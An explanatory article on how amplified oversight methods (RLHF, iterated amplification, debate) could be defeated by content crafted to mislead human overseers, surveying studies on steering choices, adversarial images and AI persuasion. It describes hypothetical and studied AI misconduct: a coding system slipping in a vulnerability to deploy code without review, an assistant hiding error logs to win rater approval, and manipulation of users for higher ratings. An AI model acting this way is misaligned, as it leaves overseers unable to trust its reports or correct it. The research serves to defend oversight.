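# Security of amplified oversight against adversarially optimised inputs

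## What is amplified oversight, and how could its human be attacked?

Amplified oversight is the use of AI systems to help a person judge AI outputs that the person could not judge well alone. Many researchers call it scalable oversight, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and most alignment methods depend somewhere on a human verdict. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find such verdicts at every stage of training, from curating data and collecting preferences to auditing the finished system and supervising its work. The overseer is the person who gives these verdicts, alone or with AI assistants.

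Some content is very likely to make overseers err. An attacker can search for such content deliberately, and a training process can also find it if the process rewards whatever the overseer approves. An assisted overseer's resistance to such content is a question of security, in roughly the same sense as for computer systems.

### Checking work that is too long to read

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for its safety research, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that writes legal contracts. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that a contract of several thousand pages does what the client wanted. Their work would produce only one verdict, and training a model can take thousands of them.

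The usual way to train on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Shah and colleagues credit to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). To train a model to draft contracts, for example, developers would have it write two versions of a clause and ask a human rater to pick the better one. They would use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which draft a rater would prefer. They would then adjust the first model, over many rounds of trial and error, so that its drafts score highly with the reward model. The method is cheap because the reward model stands in for the rater. In the 2017 work, 5,000 human labels took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

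All of this assumes that the rater can tell which draft is better. That is reasonable for one clause, but a rater comparing drafts of several thousand pages has to go by whatever is visible at a glance. Shah and colleagues note that reward models are known to favour longer answers, and they suspect that tired or unmotivated raters make this bias worse by using length as a rule of thumb for quality.

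*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed building the verdict from pieces. Its method, iterated amplification, alternates between two steps. H denotes the person and X the current model.

- **Amplification.** H receives a question about the contract, say whether the buyer could face unlimited liability. H writes a subquestion ("which clauses cap liability?"), a copy of X answers it, and H goes on to the next. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the answers into a verdict. The composite of H and the copies of X has the name Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X).
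- **Distillation.** Developers train X to predict the composite's answers directly, without the intermediate steps. The improved X then takes the assistants' place in the next round.

At the start X answers at random, so the composite is no better than H alone. X then learns to copy H's answers to simple questions. This help lets H answer slightly harder questions, which X also learns to answer, and so on. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would conclude. H never has to read the whole contract, because H can look at small parts of it as needed and pass the rest to X.

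Christiano and colleagues tested only five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and used a hand-written program in place of the human. X learned almost as fast as a model that saw the true answers, and it needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. They acknowledge that these results don't show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the method's two assumptions, that a person can see what smaller parts a task is made of and that a person can do the very small parts correctly. Neither assumption accounts for someone trying to make a small part go wrong.

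A few months earlier, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which an opponent supplies the subquestions. Two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and may reveal small extracts of a document too long for the human judge to read. The judge decides which system said the most useful true things. One debater's win is the other's loss, so if one overlooks a ruinous clause on page 2,140, the other has an incentive to quote it. Developers train both systems on the judge's verdicts.

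The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who felt sure after Alice's second statement would have decided too soon, so the debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

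A short debate can settle a very large question. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks that half. They keep halving the range in this way until one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. In complexity theory terms, a judge who can only do quick checks can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks one unopposed answer can decide only problems in the class NP, which researchers believe is much smaller.

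The proof assumes that the judge is a program that makes the last check correctly. With a human judge, the whole verdict can depend on one small judgement, and an error there carries through to the verdict. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. In their one experiment, the judge was a weak image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% without debate and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. This is encouraging, but the debaters could not fake a pixel, and a human judge, unlike a classifier, can be flattered or get tired.

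### Knowing what the AI knew

Shah and colleagues put these methods under one principle, informed oversight. An overseer would rule out misalignment if it (a) knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and (b) always correctly endorsed the output or refused to. They use "knew" very broadly, to include rules of thumb that training has built into the system but that the system could not put into words, much as a person's unconscious biases shape what they say. The principle does not cover harm that the AI had no way of foreseeing, which they class as a mistake.

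Amplified oversight, in their account, is the more modest version. It deals with one input and one output at a time, and aims for feedback as good as the person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect without limit. In the contract example, a second AI finds a flaw in a few lines and shows those lines to a lawyer, who can quickly say whether they defeat the client's purpose.

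Amplified oversight mostly addresses condition (a), with the critic or opposing debater bringing out what whoever wrote the contract knew. Condition (b) still depends on the person, who can be shown the right lines with a full explanation and still misjudge them. Shah and colleagues concede that people "may be systematically biased even for fairly simple questions", and suggest modelling and correcting for the bias if it proves to be a problem in practice. But a bias that does little harm when nobody is exploiting it can do a great deal when the content under review was found by searching for ways to exploit it.

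### Three routes to the overseer

An adversarially optimised input is content that a person or process has selected or shaped because it makes the overseer judge wrongly. The overseer can encounter it in three ways.

**An outsider plants it in the material under review.** The other party to the contract might word a clause so that reviewers skim past it, or so that an AI assistant reports it as standard. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue that the debate about human oversight has focused on effectiveness and neglected security. They model oversight as an IT application in which data passes between users, the AI system, the oversight staff and the staff's own software, and they look for threats at each exchange. In their terms, an attack only has to make the oversight less effective,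 so it need not involve breaking into a system. The methods they consider include bribery, coercion and tampering with the explanations an AI system gives for its decisions.

**A model writes it on purpose.** Here the drafter of the contract is the attacker. Shah and colleagues imagine a coding system whose reward depends on how many of its changes go live. It learns to write tests that are easy to pass and to take shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once it has earned more trust and permissions, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. This is an example of what they call deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal that people do not share. They thought it very likely that AI systems would become able to plan in this way, but put the chance that training would give a system such a goal somewhere between very unlikely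 and plausible.

**Training can select for the attack without anyone intending it.** Reviewers mark down only the errors they notice, so training does not penalise the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI systems that do alignment research, and concludes that even if no system is scheming, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2018 that an agent trained to maximise user satisfaction might manipulate its users into giving high ratings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that users prefer fluent, agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical. Searching the model for a plan to deceive would not help much against this route, since training can produce the attack without one.

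### Errors that repetition does not remove

The danger of such content depends on what kind of mistake it triggers. Suppose a lawyer misreads a clause 30% of the time through lapses of attention, and each reading is independent of the others. A majority vote of three readings is then wrong about 22% of the time, and a vote of eleven is wrong about 8% of the time. This is random error, and enough repetition can make its effect on the vote arbitrarily small.

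Now suppose the wording is so misleading that the lawyer gets it wrong 70% of the time. A majority of three readings is wrong in 78% of cases, and a majority of eleven in 92%. The error is now systematic, so repeating the question makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Adding more lawyers may not help either, because reviewers share biases, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Training a model on the verdicts doesn't fix the problem. Irving and colleagues observe that a model trained on a judge's answers can improve on them only by removing the unsystematic errors.

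AISI's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* formalises this by treating the person as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers. An oversight protocol can deal with noise by sampling the person often enough, but to deal with systematic error it has to find different questions that lead to the same conclusion and avoid the ones people get wrong. The post also explains why a low average error rate offers little reassurance. People might be wrong on only a tiny share of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer the argument into that share, so that people would get nearly every question the judge receives wrong.

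An adversarially optimised input is roughly a way of finding those questions, so security depends on how hard they are to find. The original protocols do not help much here. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, debate and iterated amplification both assume that a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask.

### Help that shields and help that carries

An AI assistant can supply the different question. It can read all several thousand pages, set the misleading clause beside the definition that reverses its meaning, and ask the lawyer about the two together. Some evidence supports this kind of help. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters with AI critics caught more bugs in model-written code than raters without them. People and models also tend to make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues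 (2026) asked 416 raters to judge 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. On 12.7% of the items, committees of three unassisted raters were right and Anthropic's model Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone.

But the lawyer now relies on the assistant to understand the contract, so anyone who can mislead the assistant could mislead the lawyer through it. An assistant built from the same model as the drafter may also miss the same problems. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) predicts that helper models will be exploitable, and argues that schemes which rely on them will fail if the main system exploits them. In ratings it describes as subjective, it puts the risk at high for debate and RLHF, and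 medium for amplification by imitation, because a system that only copies its overseer has little incentive to fool the overseer.

Shi and colleagues went on to measure what happened when raters had help. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% to 61.7% and 64.5%. Underneath, a good deal had changed:

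| Share of items the raters got right | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong (candidate answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong (divided tasks) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On the items that the models got right, the raters improved by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points. The raters therefore agreed with the models more often whether the models were right or wrong, and they corrected them less often in the cases where an overseer is most useful. The comparison is observational, so it does not prove that the assistance caused the drop. The assistants were also not trying to mislead anyone, so these figures do not directly measure how effective a deliberate attack would be.

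The way an AI assistant presents its help seems to affect how much people rely on it. In a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that an assistant made raters more accurate. However, raters relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing them only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. This leaves the judgement to the person, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can plant the evidence.

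## Can crafted content make people judge wrongly?

Crafted content can, in a broad sense, make people judge wrongly, since researchers have used optimisation to shift people's choices in simple games, image labelling and politics. The risk to an overseer depends largely on the size of the effect. A small average shift raises the error rate somewhat across many people but leaves most of them right. A reliable exploit is an input that most people get wrong, even on a second look. Adding judges does not remove this error because it is systematic. Nearly all the direct evidence is of average shifts, though some are not small. The clearest candidate for a reliable exploit involves pictures that people saw for less than a second.

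### Practising on a model of a person

Searching for inputs that fool people is slow if every attempt needs a person. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) avoided this by using a simulated player. They first fitted a small neural network to records of people playing a game, so that it predicted each player's next move. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second AI system that controlled what happened in the game and was rewarded whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

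In one game, a player chooses between two squares 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, an adversary decides which squares will carry a reward. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither is better overall. The 157 players still picked the adversary's target square 70% of the time. The adversary assigned rewards to that square when the player was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it.

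The quality of the stand-in mattered a good deal. This adversary reached 76% against the simulated human player, while one that had practised on a standard learning algorithm, with no human data, reached only 58%.

The method had a smaller effect on a task with right and wrong answers. Over 350 trials, people had to press the space bar for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could only reorder the symbols and could not see people's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average (about 3.3% of trials), compared with 9.5 (about 2.7%) when the order was random. In a third task, a ten-round investment game, the adversary played the partner who receives the player's money and decides how much to give back. It repaid generously at first, then cut back sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version trained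 to even out the two sides' earnings.

A hand-written algorithm can also bias people's choices. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe their winning entry in an international competition to bias choices in the two-square game, which the organisers ran on 3,521 people. They wrote their algorithm without machine learning, guessing that people like regularity. It placed rewards on the target square in a pattern that players could follow, and stopped the pattern whenever they strayed. Players picked the target square 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the figure Dezfouli and colleagues had reached with a trained adversary. The bias also cost players money. Those who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6.

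These effects are large by the standards of psychology, but they varied widely between people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues classed 36% of subjects as resistant to steering by rewards, and could partly predict people's susceptibility from their earlier behaviour. They propose using these predictions to protect at-risk users, but an attacker who could choose between reviewers might use them to pick the more susceptible ones.

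All the feedback in the two-square game was true. The players were misled because the adversary controlled which true facts they saw, much as the drafter of a long contract can influence which clauses a reviewer notices. But the players also had no warning and could not see whether the other square would have given a reward. Anyone who could check both squares after every round would have found that they gave rewards equally often. The result therefore applies best to an overseer who sees the work only through the system under review.

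### Pictures, and how long people look at them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a neural network mislabel the image. Perturbations that fool one network often fool others that the attacker has no access to. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether such perturbations also fool people. They gave each of ten networks an added layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does, then computed perturbations that misled all ten at once. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and pressed a button to choose one of two answers, such as cat or dog.

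People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures. To test whether the perturbations were simply spoiling the image, the researchers also added them upside down, which caused fewer mistakes. Participants also leaned towards the targeted answer when both options were wrong, such as when they had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog".

The effect seems to depend heavily on how quickly people respond. Elsayed and colleagues observe that their perturbations generally do not change people's answers when there is no time limit. Even when people saw the picture for the same few milliseconds, the bias towards the targeted answer was significant only in quick responses.

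Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In their first experiment, which appears to use the same 38 participants, perturbations raised errors by 4 to 9 percentage points when people viewed the images briefly. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbations and 8.9% with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of this gap may come from the perturbations covering useful parts of the picture. If eleven people each erred 13.5% of the time, independently, their majority would be wrong in only about 0.15% of cases. A panel could therefore deal with this effect, unless the errors are concentrated on a few images that fool nearly everyone.

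Their main experiments each used about 390 people and had no time limit. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side and had to say, for instance, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With the smallest perturbations, which changed each colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, people in one experiment chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time. Chance is 50%, and a neural network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with larger perturbations. However, people made relatively few mistakes when they had to name what was in a single picture, even with perturbations eight times as large. The perturbations therefore have some influence even on people with unlimited time to look, but mainly when they have no other basis for choosing an answer.

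Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) report a much stronger result in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They generated perturbations using networks hardened by training on adversarial images. Changes that still fool such a network tend to make sense to people too. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose between nine kinds of animal. At the largest perturbation researchers had presumed people would withstand, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Increasing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

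This fits the definition of a reliable exploit, since most viewers gave the wrong answer and the attacker could usually choose which one. It is less clear whether they were really mistaken. If an edited photograph of a dog looks like a bird to nearly everyone, "bird" may be a fair description of what is now in the picture. Elsayed and colleagues had already raised this difficulty, arguing that researchers would need a better standard of truth than human labelling to show that someone with unlimited time has been fooled. The result may also not carry over to contracts, because 800 milliseconds is still only a glance and a contract's meaning doesn't depend on how a clause strikes the reader at a glance.

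The answer options in an experiment can also make people and machines seem to agree more than they do. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined a finding that people can often guess how a network will label a strange image. One such image was an orange curve that a network had confidently labelled a volcano. The new experiment offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, all of which can have a similar shape or colour. With controls like this, agreement fell to near chance.

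In both the games and the pictures, the attack was about as good as the attacker's model of the person. Dezfouli and colleagues had to build their model from scratch, but RLHF already produces one, the reward model, as part of training.

### Persuasion by text

Most of what an overseer reads is text, and much of it argues for something. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well AI systems persuade, based on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes.

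The strongest human group in the initial comparison was 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points, relative to a chat unrelated to politics, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI by 21.3 pence.

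The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and a conversation with it contained about 37 checkable claims. When limited to human speed and message length, it made only about 12 such claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An oversight protocol can also limit message length, and debate in its original form already asks for short statements.

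The total number of claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong, with a correlation of 0.05. Failing to notice false claims is a mistake that matters directly for oversight. The 13-point shift in attitudes to a policy doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, because such attitudes have no right answer.

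Among the people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for elections, but it offers little protection to an overseer, who usually gives a verdict soon after reading the material.

All of these people had agreed to a conversation on the topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion that had to fit into ordinary chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let participants get used to it for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income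 at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion would have shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by about 21.

Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it. The estimated effect on those who did encounter it was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is also much weaker than a sustained argument. A typical covert conversation had 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

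An overseer's job is to read the material closely, so the open conversation is a better guide to oversight than the 1-point effect of covert persuasion, which failed largely because people were busy with other things. Recognising an attempt at persuasion evidently isn't enough to cancel its effect. People in the open conversation rated their chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them, and 1.28 standard deviations more biased, than people who had an unrelated chat rated theirs, yet they still moved by 21 points.

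An overseer also cannot rely on spotting manipulative tactics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. They gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro model a hidden goal, and in one condition also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. The model could change what people believed and did. But how often it used such tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a filter that looks for the tactics could miss messages that work. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a team of reviewers who do well on health questions might still be vulnerable on financial ones.

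### A careful overseer, and an attacker who can choose

The participants in these experiments were mostly online volunteers with no stake in being right. A professional overseer would have more time, some training and a reason to be suspicious. How much would each of these help?

More time clearly helps with most perturbed pictures, because a longer look brings in more evidence from the picture itself. It is less obviously useful with persuasive text. People in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had several minutes to think, but they could mainly use that time to read more of the persuader's claims. Extra time should help an overseer who can check claims against an independent source, such as the contract or the code, but without one it may only mean more exposure to persuasion. Time pressure is probably worse still. *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making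 Systems* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) cites research in which people under tight deadlines tend to follow an AI system's advice.

There is only indirect evidence on whether training helps. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Knowledge therefore seems to reduce AI's advantage somewhat, but the study did not test how well people whose job is to find errors resist persuasion, because its trained experts were doing the persuading.

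Suspicion may help more over a series of judgements than in any one of them. Fan and colleagues argue that visible errors make people stop relying on an AI system, which ends the attacker's influence. In their simulations, which had no human participants, attacking more often was not always more effective, and an attacker did better by waiting until trust was high. They also searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors. Experiments in which advisers have hidden goals, or in which RLHF-trained models mislead raters, come closer to the overseer's position because the questions have known answers.

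For judgements about text, researchers have shown average shifts, some of them large, but not a reliable exploit. Even in the conversations where AI did best against human experts, 48% of the people who began by opposing a proposal ended up supporting it. That should reassure an overseer who faces typical AI output, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker, who doesn't have to use typical output and can keep only the attempts that work best.

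The picture experiments suggest that such selection would work. Veerabadran and colleagues found that some images swayed separate groups of participants, to varying degrees, so part of the effect comes from the image, not just the viewer. The persuasion studies can't show whether the same is true of text, because every conversation was different and the results are averages over all of them. A direct test would take the few most misleading arguments from a large batch, show the same words to new judges who had time, documents and a warning, and count how many still got the answer wrong.

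## Why do methods that learn from people inherit their weaknesses?

A system that learns from a person learns only from the person's behaviour. An input that misleads the person changes that behaviour and therefore what the system learns. The system could avoid this if it could tell the person's mistakes from their preferences, but behaviour alone does not contain enough information to do that. Researchers have proposed assumptions that would supply the missing information. Most are reasonable for ordinary inputs but much less so when an adversary chooses the inputs.

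### Copying the person

Imitation is the simplest case. Suppose developers train a model to predict the verdicts of the lawyer who reviews contracts. If a certain wording makes the lawyer wrong 70% of the time, a perfect imitator is also wrong 70% of the time on that wording. If the developers have the model always give its most likely answer, it is wrong every time. Like a majority vote, this setting removes the lawyer's random lapses but makes systematic errors worse.

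An attacker can also easily practise on the imitator instead of the person, as with the simulated players that Dezfouli and colleagues used. Christiano has proposed removing inherited weaknesses by dividing the work among many copies of the overseer, but plain imitation has no step that would remove them.

### Training on approval

Imitation does not search for the lawyer's weak points, but approval training can find them without anyone intending it, because it rewards whatever outputs the lawyer approves. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

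*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what approval training favours when raters see only part of what happened. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can skip a difficult package, try to install it with ordinary logging, or try to install it while hiding any error messages. If the log does not mention the package, the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. A rater who thinks hiding is unlikely will rate such a log fairly well. Hiding errors then gets more approval on average than reporting them, so training teaches the assistant to hide them.

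The general result relies on definitions of two behaviours, deceptive inflation and overjustification. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which it looks better to the rater than it is, or zero if it looks worse. A policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error than the truly best policy and also looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it reduces the rater's underestimation but does worse in reality than the best policy. For example, an assistant is overjustifying if it prints long logs nobody wants so that a suspicious rater won't think it did nothing.

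Lang and colleagues compared a policy that wins the most approval but is not truly best with one that is truly best but does not win the most approval. They proved that, relative to the second policy, the first must do at least one of these things. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It also treats the rater as a fairly good reasoner who lacks information, an assumption they describe as optimistic. Real raters also misjudge things in plain view.

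### What the standard formula makes of a mistake

Preference inference tries to work out what a person wants from what they do. One version, inverse reinforcement learning, watches someone act and looks for a reward function, a numerical score for outcomes, that would explain the actions. People don't always choose what is best for them, so the method needs a model of how they err. The usual model assumes that they are noisily rational: the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). For two options A and B, this gives

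P(A) = exp(βR<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(βR<sub>A</sub>) + exp(βR<sub>B</sub>)).

The number β measures how reliable the person is. When β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the option with the higher reward. The reward model in RLHF is based on the same formula, so the problem below also affects approval training.

Suppose a person whom nobody has tried to influence picks contract draft A over draft B 90% of the time, and that this preference is correct. The odds are 9 to 1, so the formula gives a reward gap of ln 9 / β, or about 2.2/β, in favour of A. Now someone adds a crafted, misleading message to draft B, and the same person picks A only 10% of the time.

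| | Picks A | Inferred gap, R<sub>A</sub> − R<sub>B</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Without the message | 90% | +2.2/β |
| With the message | 10% | −2.2/β |

Collecting more choices does not correct this, because the estimate only becomes more precise around the wrong value. After 100 choices made with the message present, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly −2.9/β to −1.5/β. After 10,000, it runs from about −2.3/β to −2.1/β.

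Adjusting β does not help either. For any positive β, the formula gives the better option at least an even chance of being chosen, so it cannot represent someone who reliably picks the worse one. The formula assumes that people want whatever they choose most often, so it allows for random errors but treats systematic errors as preferences.

A more flexible learner might treat "B with the message" as a third option. It would then rate B with the message 2.2/β above A, and A 2.2/β above plain B, so the message appears to be worth 4.4/β, twice the real difference between the drafts. If the message works equally well elsewhere, a drafting model trained on this reward will learn to put it in every contract.

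### The same behaviour fits any set of values

The message might have been true. If it pointed out that draft A left the client with unlimited liability, the person was right to switch, and the learner was right to follow. The choices look the same whether the message informed the person or fooled them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They split a person into a reward function R, which covers what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases, so the observed policy is π = p(R). Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Observing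 π therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

A learner that makes the wrong assumption about a person's biases can mistake the person's errors for preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work. But a learner that assumes the wrong bias could conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

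More observation would not solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. They also use an earlier result to show that, whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Scientists often face many explanations for the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

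- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and at each moment takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and at each moment takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because the planner and the reward function together are enough to compute the behaviour. A sensible explanation probably has to be longer, because it also has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to explain why anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for something, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, in which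 the person wants the reverse of everything and reliably fails to get it.

The proof shows that the absurd explanations have low complexity, given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by the arguments that judgements of rationality differ between cultures and that nobody has yet found a simple way to infer values from behaviour. The conjecture seems plausible, but even without it the mirror-image result would be enough to defeat a learner that relied on simplicity.

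Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same framework to manipulation. A system might show people manipulative advertisements and conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. "The advertisement changed what they want" and "the advertisement overrode what they want" predict the same purchases. Even a learner that strongly favours the second explanation can have a reason to manipulate. Suppose that serving someone's original wishes is worth 10 points, but the system could instead give them a craving that is easy to satisfy. Doing so is worth 100 points if the craving counts as a real preference, and 9.5 points if only their original wishes count. If the system assigns a 1% chance to the craving being a real preference, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4 points, which is more than the 10 points for serving the original wishes.

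People still judge one another's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, not drawn from observation alone, about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. A learner needs some of these assumptions too, and the replies to the theorem differ mainly in which ones they supply.

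### Learning the biases

One reply is to have the learner infer a person's biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this with simulated people in a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some were unbiased. Each type had a noisy and a noiseless version, making 12 in all. A neural network learned how each one planned, then inferred what that person wanted from their behaviour. The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward someone would collect by acting on its conclusions.

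The theorem shows that this is impossible without assumptions, so the experiments added some. Every version of the learner assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also had the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. Another had no true rewards but started from the assumption that the person was close to rational.

| Method | Share of available reward, average |
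|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learns biases, with some known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns biases, starting near rationality | 86.4% |
| Learns biases, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The version in the last row illustrates the theorem. It recovered almost nothing of what people wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour best. In new grids, it predicted 72.4% of an unbiased planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near rationality. A learner can therefore predict people very well without learning what they value, and a test of its predictions would not reveal the failure.

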